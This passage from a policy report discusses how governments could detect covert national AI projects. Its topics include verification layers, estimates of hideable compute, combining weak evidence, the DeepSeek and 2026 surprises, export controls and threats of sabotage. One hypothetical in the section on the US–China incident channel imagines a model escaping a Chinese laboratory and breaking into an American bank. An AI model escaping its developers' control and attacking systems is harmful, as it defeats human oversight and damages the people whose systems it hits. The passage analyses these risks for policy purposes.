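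A whistleblower also has to be believed. Commenters on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* pointed out that if a whistleblower claimed AI was rapidly speeding up research, people might dismiss it as more hype from the AI industry. They thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as examples of research the models had produced. Taking proof out of a secure laboratory is much riskier than describing what happens there. Officials who have heard several false rumours may also ignore a true one.

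Researchers who study verification disagree about how useful whistleblowers would be. Scher and Thiergart think programmes that protect and reward them are likely to be effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes their effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. The more cautious view seems right for a state project, because the government can limit who knows about it.

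### Checking in several ways at once

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. One uses security features built into AI chips to record what the chips do. Two use separate devices, one to copy the data passing between chips and one to measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

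Scher and Thiergart would first locate the chips, through inspections or hardware that reports each chip's location. They then look for ways to confirm that the owners aren't using the chips for a forbidden training run. In one proposal, inspectors would limit the connections between groups of chips. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions, which takes little outside communication, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

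| | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against failure | Six largely independent layers | Tracking chips, then several checks on their use |
| Size of project covered | Thousands of chips used for several months | Possibly even fairly small data centres |
| Available soonest | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Physical inspections, whistleblowers, interviews |
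| Main technical obstacle | States could get around the hardware until engineers improve it | Most methods need years of research |
| Finding hidden data centres | Satellite pictures as a less robust supplement | Difficult, so better to track the chips |

Both schemes rely on some cooperation from the monitored country. The main exception is national intelligence, which Baker and colleagues describe as harder for third parties to check.

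The six layers may also be less independent than they look against a well-planned covert project. Inspectors can't attach monitoring devices to chips they don't know about. If the team is small and loyal, whistleblower programmes, interviews and an intelligence agency's attempts to recruit a team member could all fail. A government that hid its chips and chose its staff carefully might therefore weaken all six layers at once. The layers would work much better against a company with thousands of employees that was breaking the rules in a declared data centre.

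### How much computing power could China hide?

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development until they can make it safe. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. In a supplement on covert projects, the group tried to estimate how much China could keep out of this system.

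The supplement's main estimate is that a competent Chinese diversion could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post about further research. The range is an 80 per cent interval, so the forecasters see a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. They assume that China starts a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its own policies competently. American analysts might also have strong suspicions well before they had unambiguous evidence.

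In the scenario, about 200 million H100-equivalents exist at the start of 2029. On that basis, the interval runs from about 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate is 1.5 million, but one forecaster explained that this figure does not yet allow for detection. The reader then asked how that fitted with the phrase about unambiguous evidence, and no one answered in the discussion.

The estimate seems to cover the evidence produced by the diversion itself. The project would then have to stay hidden for years, and each year would give someone another chance to notice or leak something. The forecasters think other countries would very likely detect a project of that size, though they are less sure of this than of their other conclusions. According to a passage quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project blog, they put the chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast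 enough to win at under 10 per cent, given the scenario's events.

Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives a simplified version of these figures. He says that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that China might hide the other 1.5 per cent. The 1.5 per cent figure is slightly above the top of the quoted interval, so it is better understood as a pessimistic case than as the central estimate.

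Recent smuggling suggests that the pessimistic case deserves attention. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips equals about a third of China's total compute and about 3 per cent of the AI computing power sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. That 3 per cent is more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. But the smugglers exploited weak enforcement, which the scenario assumes the United States would fix. They also sold to many buyers, whereas a covert project would have to gather the chips under one organisation's control.

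The forecasters believe that a hidden project would progress slowly because it would have so little compute. They estimate that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, about six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same ratio held for the next tenfold cut, a project with 1 per cent of the compute would take 36 years to make the progress that took everyone else a year. Using the ends of the interval gives 12 and 64 years. Alexander reports that the group itself calculated somewhat more than a decade for a hidden project.

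The group doubts parts of its model. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects, and they say further work could improve the analysis considerably. Most of their uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. They also want better estimates of how much a project could gain by distilling other models, and of whether developers can prevent theft of model weights. Distillation or stolen weights would let a covert project benefit from compute it never had.

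One reader of the blog objected that China could sign the agreement mainly to slow the United States and run a covert project as a bonus, in which case a low chance of success would not deter it. This is a fair criticism of using the 10 per cent figure to predict whether China would cheat, but it doesn't change how likely the project is to succeed.

### Combining weak evidence

Analysts are unlikely to find a single piece of evidence that proves a covert project exists, so they have to combine weaker indicators. They can do this using likelihood ratios. An indicator's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the project exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the project doesn't. A ratio above 1 makes the project more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely.

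As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose analysts start with a 10 per cent chance that a country has a covert project, which is the same as odds of 1 to 9. They learn that a large shipment of chips has disappeared, which they consider three times as likely if there is a project. Several leading researchers then leave their jobs without saying where they are going, which is four times as likely if there is one. Finally, infrared pictures of the suspected sites show no unusual heat, which is only half as likely if there is one. The analysts multiply the odds by all three ratios:

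(1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 6 ÷ 9

Odds of 6 to 9 are a 40 per cent chance. The analysts should now take the possibility of a project seriously, but it is still more likely that none exists. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. Colleagues who began at 1 per cent and accepted the same ratios would end at about 6 per cent.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the indicators are independent, meaning that the missing chips make the researchers' departures no more or less likely, both when there is a covert project and when there is not. But a new private company could have bought the chips through an unreliable dealer and hired the researchers, giving both indicators the same innocent cause. If the departures add no further evidence once the analysts know about the chips, their ratio is 1 instead of 4, and the final probability falls from 40 to 14 per cent.

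A second source is most useful when it would be wrong for different reasons from the first. For example, an engineer's account and a customs record work well together, because an engineer who lies usually can't alter shipping documents in another country.

### Searching a thousand sites

Searching for a hidden site is even harder than judging a suspicion about a whole country, because there are so many innocent places to check. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 industrial sites contains a covert AI project, and analysts have a test that flags the real site 90 per cent of the time and each innocent site 5 per cent of the time.

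On average, they will flag about 50 innocent sites and 0.9 real ones. The chance that a flagged site is real is 0.9 ÷ 50.85, or just under 2 per cent. A minister told that the test was "90 per cent accurate" might badly misunderstand what a flag meant. The calculation assumes that a hidden site exists. If there were only a 10 per cent chance of that, a flagged site would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of being real.

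The test is still useful, because it cuts the list from 1,000 sites to about 51. If the analysts then apply a second, independent test with the same error rates to the flagged sites, only two or three false positives are likely to remain, and the chance that a remaining site is real rises to about 24 per cent. A third such test raises it to about 85 per cent. But each test can miss the real site, so the chance that all three flag it is only 73 per cent.

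These improvements disappear if the tests make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the wrongly flagged sites are ordinary data centres, and the second test also relies on something every data centre has, such as heavy power use. It would flag all of those again, and only about 3 per cent of the remaining sites would be real. Analysts would do better to follow a satellite search with purchase records or a human source than with another satellite search.

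An intelligence agency that finds 51 suspicious buildings in a rival country can't send inspectors inside, so it needs other signs to distinguish a covert project from an ordinary business.

### How small could a dangerous project be?

One view is that compute sets the pace of AI progress, so a project small enough to hide would soon fall behind. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) predicts that developers will depend more on compute as AI systems gain a wider range of capabilities. Kokotajlo also thinks that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with openly declared ones. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario claimed that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, because researchers need big experiments to find and test improvements. The participant gave no source for the figure, and the forecasters behind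 the scenario list the question as one that needs research.

Another participant disagreed, expecting researchers to discover, and probably publish, an algorithm efficient enough for a small project to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Nobody has found such an algorithm, but Alexander accepts a weaker form of the argument. He expects chips and algorithms to keep improving until universities can afford enough computing power to train a dangerous model. Agreements that depend on tracking chips would then stop working, because anyone could hide the few machines required.

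A covert project could get these methods without discovering them itself, by reading published research, stealing unpublished methods, or recruiting people who know them. The AI Futures Project expects new algorithms to reach covert projects in these ways, so its plan restricts algorithmic progress and lets the declared projects advance mainly by adding compute, which is harder to copy.

The two views partly concern different dangers. If the danger is that a rival will overtake everyone else, a hidden project has to keep up with competitors who may have 100 times as much compute and can use the same published algorithms, so compute probably does determine the pace of progress. If the danger is that somebody will build a model able to attack power grids or help make a biological weapon, the project only has to reach a certain level of ability, which takes less compute every year. DeepSeek's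 models, for example, outscored GPT-4 with much less training compute. A hidden project with a fixed number of chips would benefit from the same trend.

The danger of a hidden project also depends on what other countries are doing. A member of the AI Futures Project argued that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under the group's plan, because the declared projects would keep advancing. The advantage might be large if every other country had stopped developing AI and dismantled its chip factories, since the covert project could then spend years improving its algorithms without competition. A critic replied that most of the chips would wear out after about five years, which would be a serious problem if replacements were no longer available. The critic also guessed that spies would be more than 70 per cent likely to find the project.

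Theft could make even a small project dangerous, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A government that stole a frontier model's weights could use the model for cyber attacks without training one of its own. Verification that covers only large training runs, which use thousands of chips for months, could miss this. The best chance of detecting the theft might be at the laboratory that lost the weights.

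## How much warning could intelligence give?

Intelligence could probably give a government a year or more of warning that a rival will have much greater computing power. It would give much less warning that a particular model is dangerous, and might give none until the developer releases the model. The two AI surprises that American officials have discussed most openly, in January 2025 and June 2026, both involved Chinese companies that published much of their work.

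### Stages, quantities and tests

A nuclear programme goes through recognisable stages, needs a minimum amount of fissile material, and often leads to a test. AI development has stages too. A developer obtains chips, installs them in a data centre, then trains, tests and releases a model. But outsiders can usually see only the chips, the building and the release, and a developer can reuse a data centre for one model after another. If analysts see a half-built enrichment plant, they know it has not yet produced any uranium for a bomb. If they see a finished data centre, they can't tell from it whether its owner is about to train a dangerous model or already has one.

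Training compute is the obvious substitute for the IAEA's significant quantity, but better algorithms keep lowering the amount a developer needs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), a report on a September 2025 meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol, suggests thresholds based on what a system can do. Examples include automating a large part of research and development, working alone for long periods, and contributing meaningfully to military decisions. Governments would pair each threshold with signposts, which are events that show a system is getting close to it.

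These thresholds describe the danger better than a chip count does, but they are hard to apply. Reasonable people could disagree about what counts as a large part of research, and the participants expected such abilities to emerge unevenly.

Models can still reach a more precise threshold earlier than expected. A background paper for the meeting reported that leading models could complete, half the time, software tasks that take people just over two hours, and that this task length was doubling every seven months. On that trend, a government with a ten-hour threshold would have expected models to reach it in about January 2027. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was already 11.3 hours in June 2026.

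Intelligence analysts need a standard for deciding when a foreign model deserves an urgent warning, but the United States has not published a clear threshold even for its own companies' models. In August 2026, five Democratic senators criticised the Trump administration's "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

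The release of a model is the closest equivalent to a nuclear test, because it gives outsiders their first good evidence of what the model can do. A developer's private tests produce no signal comparable to the seismic waves from an underground explosion. If a company releases a model by publishing its weights, everyone can obtain the model as soon as they can measure it, whereas other countries learned about India's 1974 nuclear test without acquiring a device.

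### Indicators and their innocent explanations

An agency could watch for changes that often accompany a secret project, but each of them also has an ordinary explanation.

| Indicator | Explanation without a covert project | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A large chip diversion | Smugglers are supplying many commercial buyers | Whether the chips end up under one organisation's control |
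| Sudden secrecy in publications | The company wants to keep its methods from competitors | Whether similar companies have also stopped publishing |
| Staff moved to closed sites | The company fears theft, or a competitor has hired them | Who pays for the site and who guards it |
| A jump in automated research | Better AI tools have gone on sale to everyone | Whether other laboratories sped up at the same time |

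Analysts can also discover chip diversions too late. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* published its analysis of suspicious server shipments from Malaysia in September 2026, using trade figures for 2024 and 2025. By then, the buyers had had at least eight months, and in some cases more than two years, to use the chips. An intelligence agency might learn of a diversion sooner from an informant or an intercepted message.

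In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. A lack of publications is a weaker clue in AI because leading American companies already keep their research secret for commercial reasons. Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence, told a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast that these companies don't publish their findings or let employees discuss their work. Open publication doesn't always prevent surprise either, since DeepSeek published its methods and still surprised Washington.

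Zegart's own research suggests a way to notice missing staff. Five DeepSeek papers named 223 contributors, and her research assistant used AI tools to find career information for 201 of them. An analyst could use such a list to check whether an unusual number of people later disappeared from public view. But DeepSeek could prevent this by no longer naming contributors. More than half of the researchers had never trained outside China, so they may also have few foreign colleagues who would notice if they went quiet.

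Automated research may be the most important of these indicators and is probably the hardest to see from outside. Some signs are public. For example, Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Better tools probably explain part of the rise, but mathematicians may also have become more willing to admit using them. If a company automated its own research, outsiders might notice only that it was releasing better models more often, which it could also do by hiring more people.

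### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 January 2025 and claimed that it outperformed OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Share prices fell around the world, and within days DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the American agencies had been "caught off guard", according to the Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. The Japan Times reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, later said people had believed Chinese models were years behind until DeepSeek showed that the gap was only months.

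Much about DeepSeek was public before then. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* notes that Chinese media had published admiring profiles of the company since 2023. They described its aim of building human-level AI and the large office it was opening in Beijing's main technology district. SemiAnalysis had also written about its abilities. The company's home city, Hangzhou, ran China's largest programme of vouchers for computing power, worth up to about $34 million a year. DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online in November and released V3, the model on which it built R1, in December.

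Much of the shock came from DeepSeek's claim that it had trained V3 for $5.576 million. To get this figure, the company multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told Congress that this covered only the final, successful training run. It left out hundreds of earlier experiments and the cost of running the finished model for users, so comparing it with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies spent developing models was misleading.

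The claim was plausible as the cost of one training run. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Over 2.8 million chip-hours, that is about 3.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip. This is a third of the maximum 16-bit speed of DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips, a believable rate for a training run. The check is not fully independent, because Epoch's estimate also relies on details that DeepSeek published.

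Outside estimates differed greatly from DeepSeek's own figure for V3 because they measured other things. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the V3 figure. Both figures could be right, because DeepSeek could use the same servers for many experiments and several models.

Some Americans suspected the company was lying. Warner told reporters he wasn't sure DeepSeek was as powerful as it said, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Others took the low cost as proof that American controls on chip exports did not matter. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage rejected this in an interview with ChinaTalk. He noted that DeepSeek had become efficient because it lacked chips, and that the company itself called the controls its main obstacle.

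Officials had heard that the gap was small. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company had told members of the National Security Council and others that it was four to six months ahead, according to The Washington Times (2025). R1 appeared just over four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models but less than seven weeks after the full version of o1, so the estimate was either about right or far too high, depending on which model is the starting point.

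What the intelligence agencies knew is still secret. The Cipher Brief cites reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. But senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, so The Cipher Brief infers that the agencies had not warned them what DeepSeek had achieved or what it meant. Alternatively, an agency may have written a warning that never reached the right people.

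The Cipher Brief blames the agencies' focus on traditional military threats. It recommends a centre for economic and technological intelligence, regular assessments of new technologies, and easier contact between analysts and American companies. At the time, analysts needed approval to contact a company because the agencies treated such conversations as intelligence collection.

This criticism relies partly on hindsight. Many Chinese start-ups had ambitious founders, new offices and flattering press coverage, and an analyst who raised the alarm about all of them would soon have lost readers. DeepSeek's technical papers and the R1 preview were better evidence, because they showed results. Zegart says that DeepSeek surprised investors and the CIA but not the AI faculty at Stanford University, who had followed it for a couple of years.

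### June 2026

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, ranked second in Arena's public comparison of models for web development. The testing company Artificial Analysis placed it alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the running cost. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, prominent people in Silicon Valley praised the model, and it renewed the argument about how quickly China was catching up.

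Six days later, the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies warned that AI would transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They advised organisations to install security updates faster, replace old systems and rehearse their response to an attack. The statement did not mention China, Japan or any particular model, and gave no evidence for its timeline.

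The link to foreign models comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published the same week. Officials told Axios that the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. According to Axios, both countries had gained on the most dangerous American models faster than intelligence agencies expected.

Fugu Ultra, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is an orchestrator, a system that passes each task to whichever of several publicly available models seems best suited. Sakana claims that it can match Anthropic's Mythos this way. If the claim is true, a company can offer frontier abilities without a frontier training run, and an agency that monitored only chips and data centres would not detect them. However, Fugu Ultra depends on other companies' models, and those companies could refuse it access.

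Outsiders can't check whether the models advanced faster than the agencies expected, because the agencies have not published their forecasts. Historians could score the nuclear estimates only after governments declassified them. Public estimates of the American lead also varied. That month Sacks put it at six to nine months, while Stanford University's annual AI report suggested that China had largely erased it.

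GLM-5.2 was a smaller advance than its reception suggested. On Epoch AI's capability index, the scores of Z.ai's earlier models had risen from 143.8 in December 2025 to 150.7 in April 2026. Extending that trend gives about 155 by mid-June. GLM-5.2 scored 152.7, well below the best American model, at 161.3, and slightly below a Chinese model that Alibaba had released in May. Epoch sometimes revises old scores, so analysts at the time may have seen slightly different numbers, but they could still have seen the rise.

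Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released in July, also surprised Silicon Valley and reached third place in Artificial Analysis's ranking. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### Failing to collect and failing to read

When an agency misses something, it helps to ask whether a well-informed person could have given the warning without secret information. For DeepSeek, the Stanford faculty could have given much of it, so the surprise was mainly a failure to read public evidence. An agency could remedy this fairly cheaply by hiring AI researchers, reading technical papers, and testing each new Chinese model on the day it comes out.

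A failure to collect intelligence needs a different remedy, because the evidence exists only inside a laboratory or a factory. Warner's example is an advanced chip that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, made despite American export controls. Outsiders could learn little about the chip before it appeared in a product. In an interview that Newsio (2025) quotes, Warner said it caught American officials off guard, and that the agencies had seriously expanded their spying on AI, chips and biotechnology only in the previous two or three years.

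Unreleased models raise the same difficulty. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese laboratories might have very good models that they keep private. Pukar Hamal, who runs a security company, doubted that China had enough advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier. Neither offered direct evidence, and public papers can't show who is right. Better readers of those papers would have helped with DeepSeek, but only human sources or intercepts are likely to reveal a finished model that its developer keeps secret.

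Even a correct and timely warning may change little. In 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Small operators kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay to replace it.

### The pace of models and the pace of estimates

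The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which summarises Epoch AI's data, reports that the lead on the index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before this period, and no later model has led for 100 days.

These changes often matter less than they seem to. Epoch counts any model with a higher score as a new leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and the lead sometimes passes between two models from the same company. It has never passed to China, whose models were at least four months behind throughout the period, according to Epoch's figures.

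| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| A model's stay at the top of Epoch AI's index | About 7 weeks (median) |
| A doubling of AI's cyber capabilities, according to IFP | About 5 months |
| Chinese models' lag behind American ones, in most estimates | 4–8 months |
| One public threat assessment to the next | 12 months |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre, from land clearing to three buildings in use | Less than 3 years |

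US intelligence agencies published their 2026 threat assessment on 18 March. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the assessment called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said it aimed to take the lead by 2030. Five weeks later, a new model topped Epoch's index. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all appeared before the next annual assessment was due.

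An annual document can still be useful for judgements that change slowly, such as what China's leaders hope to achieve by 2030. The agencies also brief officials in secret throughout the year, so the public assessment is a poor guide to how fast they can react. The public assessment is also not a suitable way for companies or the public to learn what a foreign model can do now.

Speed matters more for some dangers than for others. Armed forces need years to turn a new model into a battlefield advantage, according to The Cipher Brief, so a lead of a few months means little to them. But an attacker can use a model to look for flaws in a bank's software on the day the model is published. Three months' warning would be too late for a bank that needs a year to replace an old computer system, but early for a general considering how a rival might use AI in a war.

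### When nobody decides to build a weapon

At some point, a government that wants a nuclear weapon has to decide to make one, and intelligence agencies try to find out whether it has made that decision. A commercial AI model can become dangerous without any such decision. A company that only wants to sell a good programming tool may also produce a good hacking tool, and its government may not know what the model can do until customers have it.

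Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought that competition between companies was driving the race to build advanced AI more than government strategy was. They also thought China cared more about spreading AI through its economy than about reaching human-level AI first. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told the Senate that governments struggle to understand the technology partly because they are not the ones developing it.

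China's government does play some part, however. The House Homeland Security Committee regards the release of open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent on them. In September 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the American cyber security agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, probably "with knowledge of the Chinese government". China's embassy called the accusation a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry (Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Even if the government knew about the copying, it may not have ordered it, and neither knowing nor ordering would show that China's leaders wanted a model that could attack banks.

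Once a model exists, analysts would still want to know whether the company plans to publish the weights, whether the armed forces have a copy, and how they intend to use it. But leaders who decide to misuse a model already running on a company's servers may need only days to begin, whereas a state that decides to turn its civilian nuclear industry to weapons usually needs months or years. Waiting for evidence of hostile intent would therefore give an intelligence agency very little warning, so it has to start by assessing what a model can do and who can use it.

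### Watching what changes slowly

AI models can advance quickly, but they depend on chip factories, power stations and large data centres, which take years to build and are hard to hide. An agency that tracks these facilities can estimate how much computing power a rival could have in two years, even if it can't predict what models the rival will build.

Such forecasts are better when analysts watch the parts of the supply chain that limit production. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the main limits on AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. A new Chinese memory factory could therefore be a better early sign of more AI chips than another processor factory. It might also give more than a year's notice, because its operators have to install the machines and learn to make memory reliably before they can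 supply many chips.

The objection is that this kind of warning is vague. It would not have predicted GLM-5.3, which needed no new pre-training run, or Fugu Ultra, which needed no frontier training run at all. Zegart argues that AI can't be controlled like nuclear material, since much of the ability to build it is "right inside people's heads". Her point also applies to warning. Slow inputs can show which countries will be able to train and run very large models, but not when one of those models will gain a dangerous capability. Similarly, years before India tested a bomb, American agencies knew that it could, but not when it would.

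The best short-term warning may come from American laboratories. Chinese models have usually matched American ones after several months, so when a new American model has a dangerous ability, an open-weight model may soon have it too. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed unusual skill at cyberattacks in April 2026, a lag of four to eight months implied a Chinese equivalent between August and December. GLM-5.3 came out in August and wrote working attacks on software flaws almost as often as Mythos, though it still seemed weaker at longer attacks.

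This method costs little and needs no spies, but the lag could shrink or grow, and American companies would have to tell their government promptly what their unreleased models can do. It would give no warning if a Chinese laboratory developed a dangerous ability first.

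## What happens when governments act on this intelligence?

Governments can use intelligence about foreign AI to direct export controls, prepare defences, support an agreement, or threaten and sabotage a rival's project. A mistaken estimate does the least harm when a government uses it only to strengthen its own defences, and the most when it leads to an attack.

### Export controls and defences

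Officials who enforce export controls need names. An intercepted message that links a trading company in Malaysia to a Chinese laboratory helps them decide whether to license a sale to that company and whose other orders to examine. Knowing only that smugglers carry hundreds of thousands of chips doesn't help with either decision. But if officials act on the message, the smugglers will learn that someone has discovered their front company and set up another, and analysts will lose the one they were watching.

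China could restrict exports too. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Many critical data centre parts come mostly or only from China. Gladstone expects China to delay deliveries if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Gladstone would treat longer waits for transformers and generators as a sign that China was keeping them for its own data centres. However, demand has already created waiting lists of several years for many of these parts, so a delay would be weak evidence of this.

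Defences are useful even when the estimate behind them is wrong. If officials expect a dangerous hacking model in October and it arrives a year later, the hospitals that repaired their software early have lost little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, base their strategy on this idea. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, whether progress is fast or slow. But some dangers may arrive before anyone can prepare defences. IFP gives the example of an engineered virus that spreads before scientists have developed countermeasures.

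### Supporting an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and check how their owners use them, while each country's intelligence agencies looked for undeclared sites.

Inspections would make the agencies' search easier. In the earlier example of 1,000 industrial sites, a flagged site had less than a 2 per cent chance of containing a secret project. If inspectors had already cleared 900 of the sites, the same test would produce about five false alarms instead of 50, and the chance would rise to 15 per cent. This works only if the inspectors haven't mistakenly cleared the site where the project is hidden.

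The agreement would also have to let inspectors follow up the agencies' tips at undeclared sites, as the IAEA can under an Additional Protocol. But sharing a tip can expose its source. For example, an engineer might tell the CIA about 20,000 chips hidden in a factory, when only 12 people know they are there. If American diplomats then describe the chips in detail, Chinese security officers have only 12 people to investigate. The engineer could go to prison, and other potential informants would notice. A technical source may be even easier to lose, because a laboratory that learns how an agency got into its network can close the gap.

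The agency could reveal only the factory's address, or wait until it had satellite pictures that supported the story. Revealing only the address would require other governments to trust an unexplained claim, which is harder after Iraq in 2003, while waiting would give the project more time.

Some researchers doubt that governments will agree to inspections. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine both commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel that sets standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, to make military AI recognisable. Companies would have a commercial reason to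 join if governments bought only from members. But a state that wanted to hide a military system would have no reason to mark it, and the standards would not cover a civilian model that was dangerous in itself.

### The American–Chinese dialogue

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP then recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

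On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

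An incident channel could help when intelligence is too slow. If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into an American bank, Chinese officials could use it to tell American analysts that it was an accident before they concluded that China had attacked. The analysts would still have to check that claim, because a government that had ordered the attack might say the same thing. Talks give neither country a right to inspect the other's laboratories.

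### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will stop one another from dominating AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tries to. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

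1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that it could overpower its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. The rivals could not trust it to hold back, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. A lead of a few months could then become decisive.
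4. Rivals will be watching for this and can recognise it in time.
5. They can stop it, because large data centres are hard to hide or bury, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.
6. A government that expects sabotage will therefore avoid an open bid for dominance.

Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres. To reduce the risk of war, the plan calls for governments to explain what would provoke them, build data centres away from cities, and introduce inspections.

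The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. But MAIM depends on striking before the rival finishes, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that peace lasted during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to stay ready to do so.

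Critics also question how much power superintelligence would bring. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI will not let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons or block every missile. The attacker could not rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys and keep important systems off networks. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country takes over. These are good reasons for leaders to stay calm, but Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that fear of a weapon that could never work might still lead a government to attack.

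A game-theory model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports the prediction that states would sabotage each other. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperating. In the model, the US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. The model therefore gives little reason to hope that threats of sabotage would keep the peace. Its results depend on the rewards and losses that its author assigned to each choice.

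### Could rivals see a project in time?

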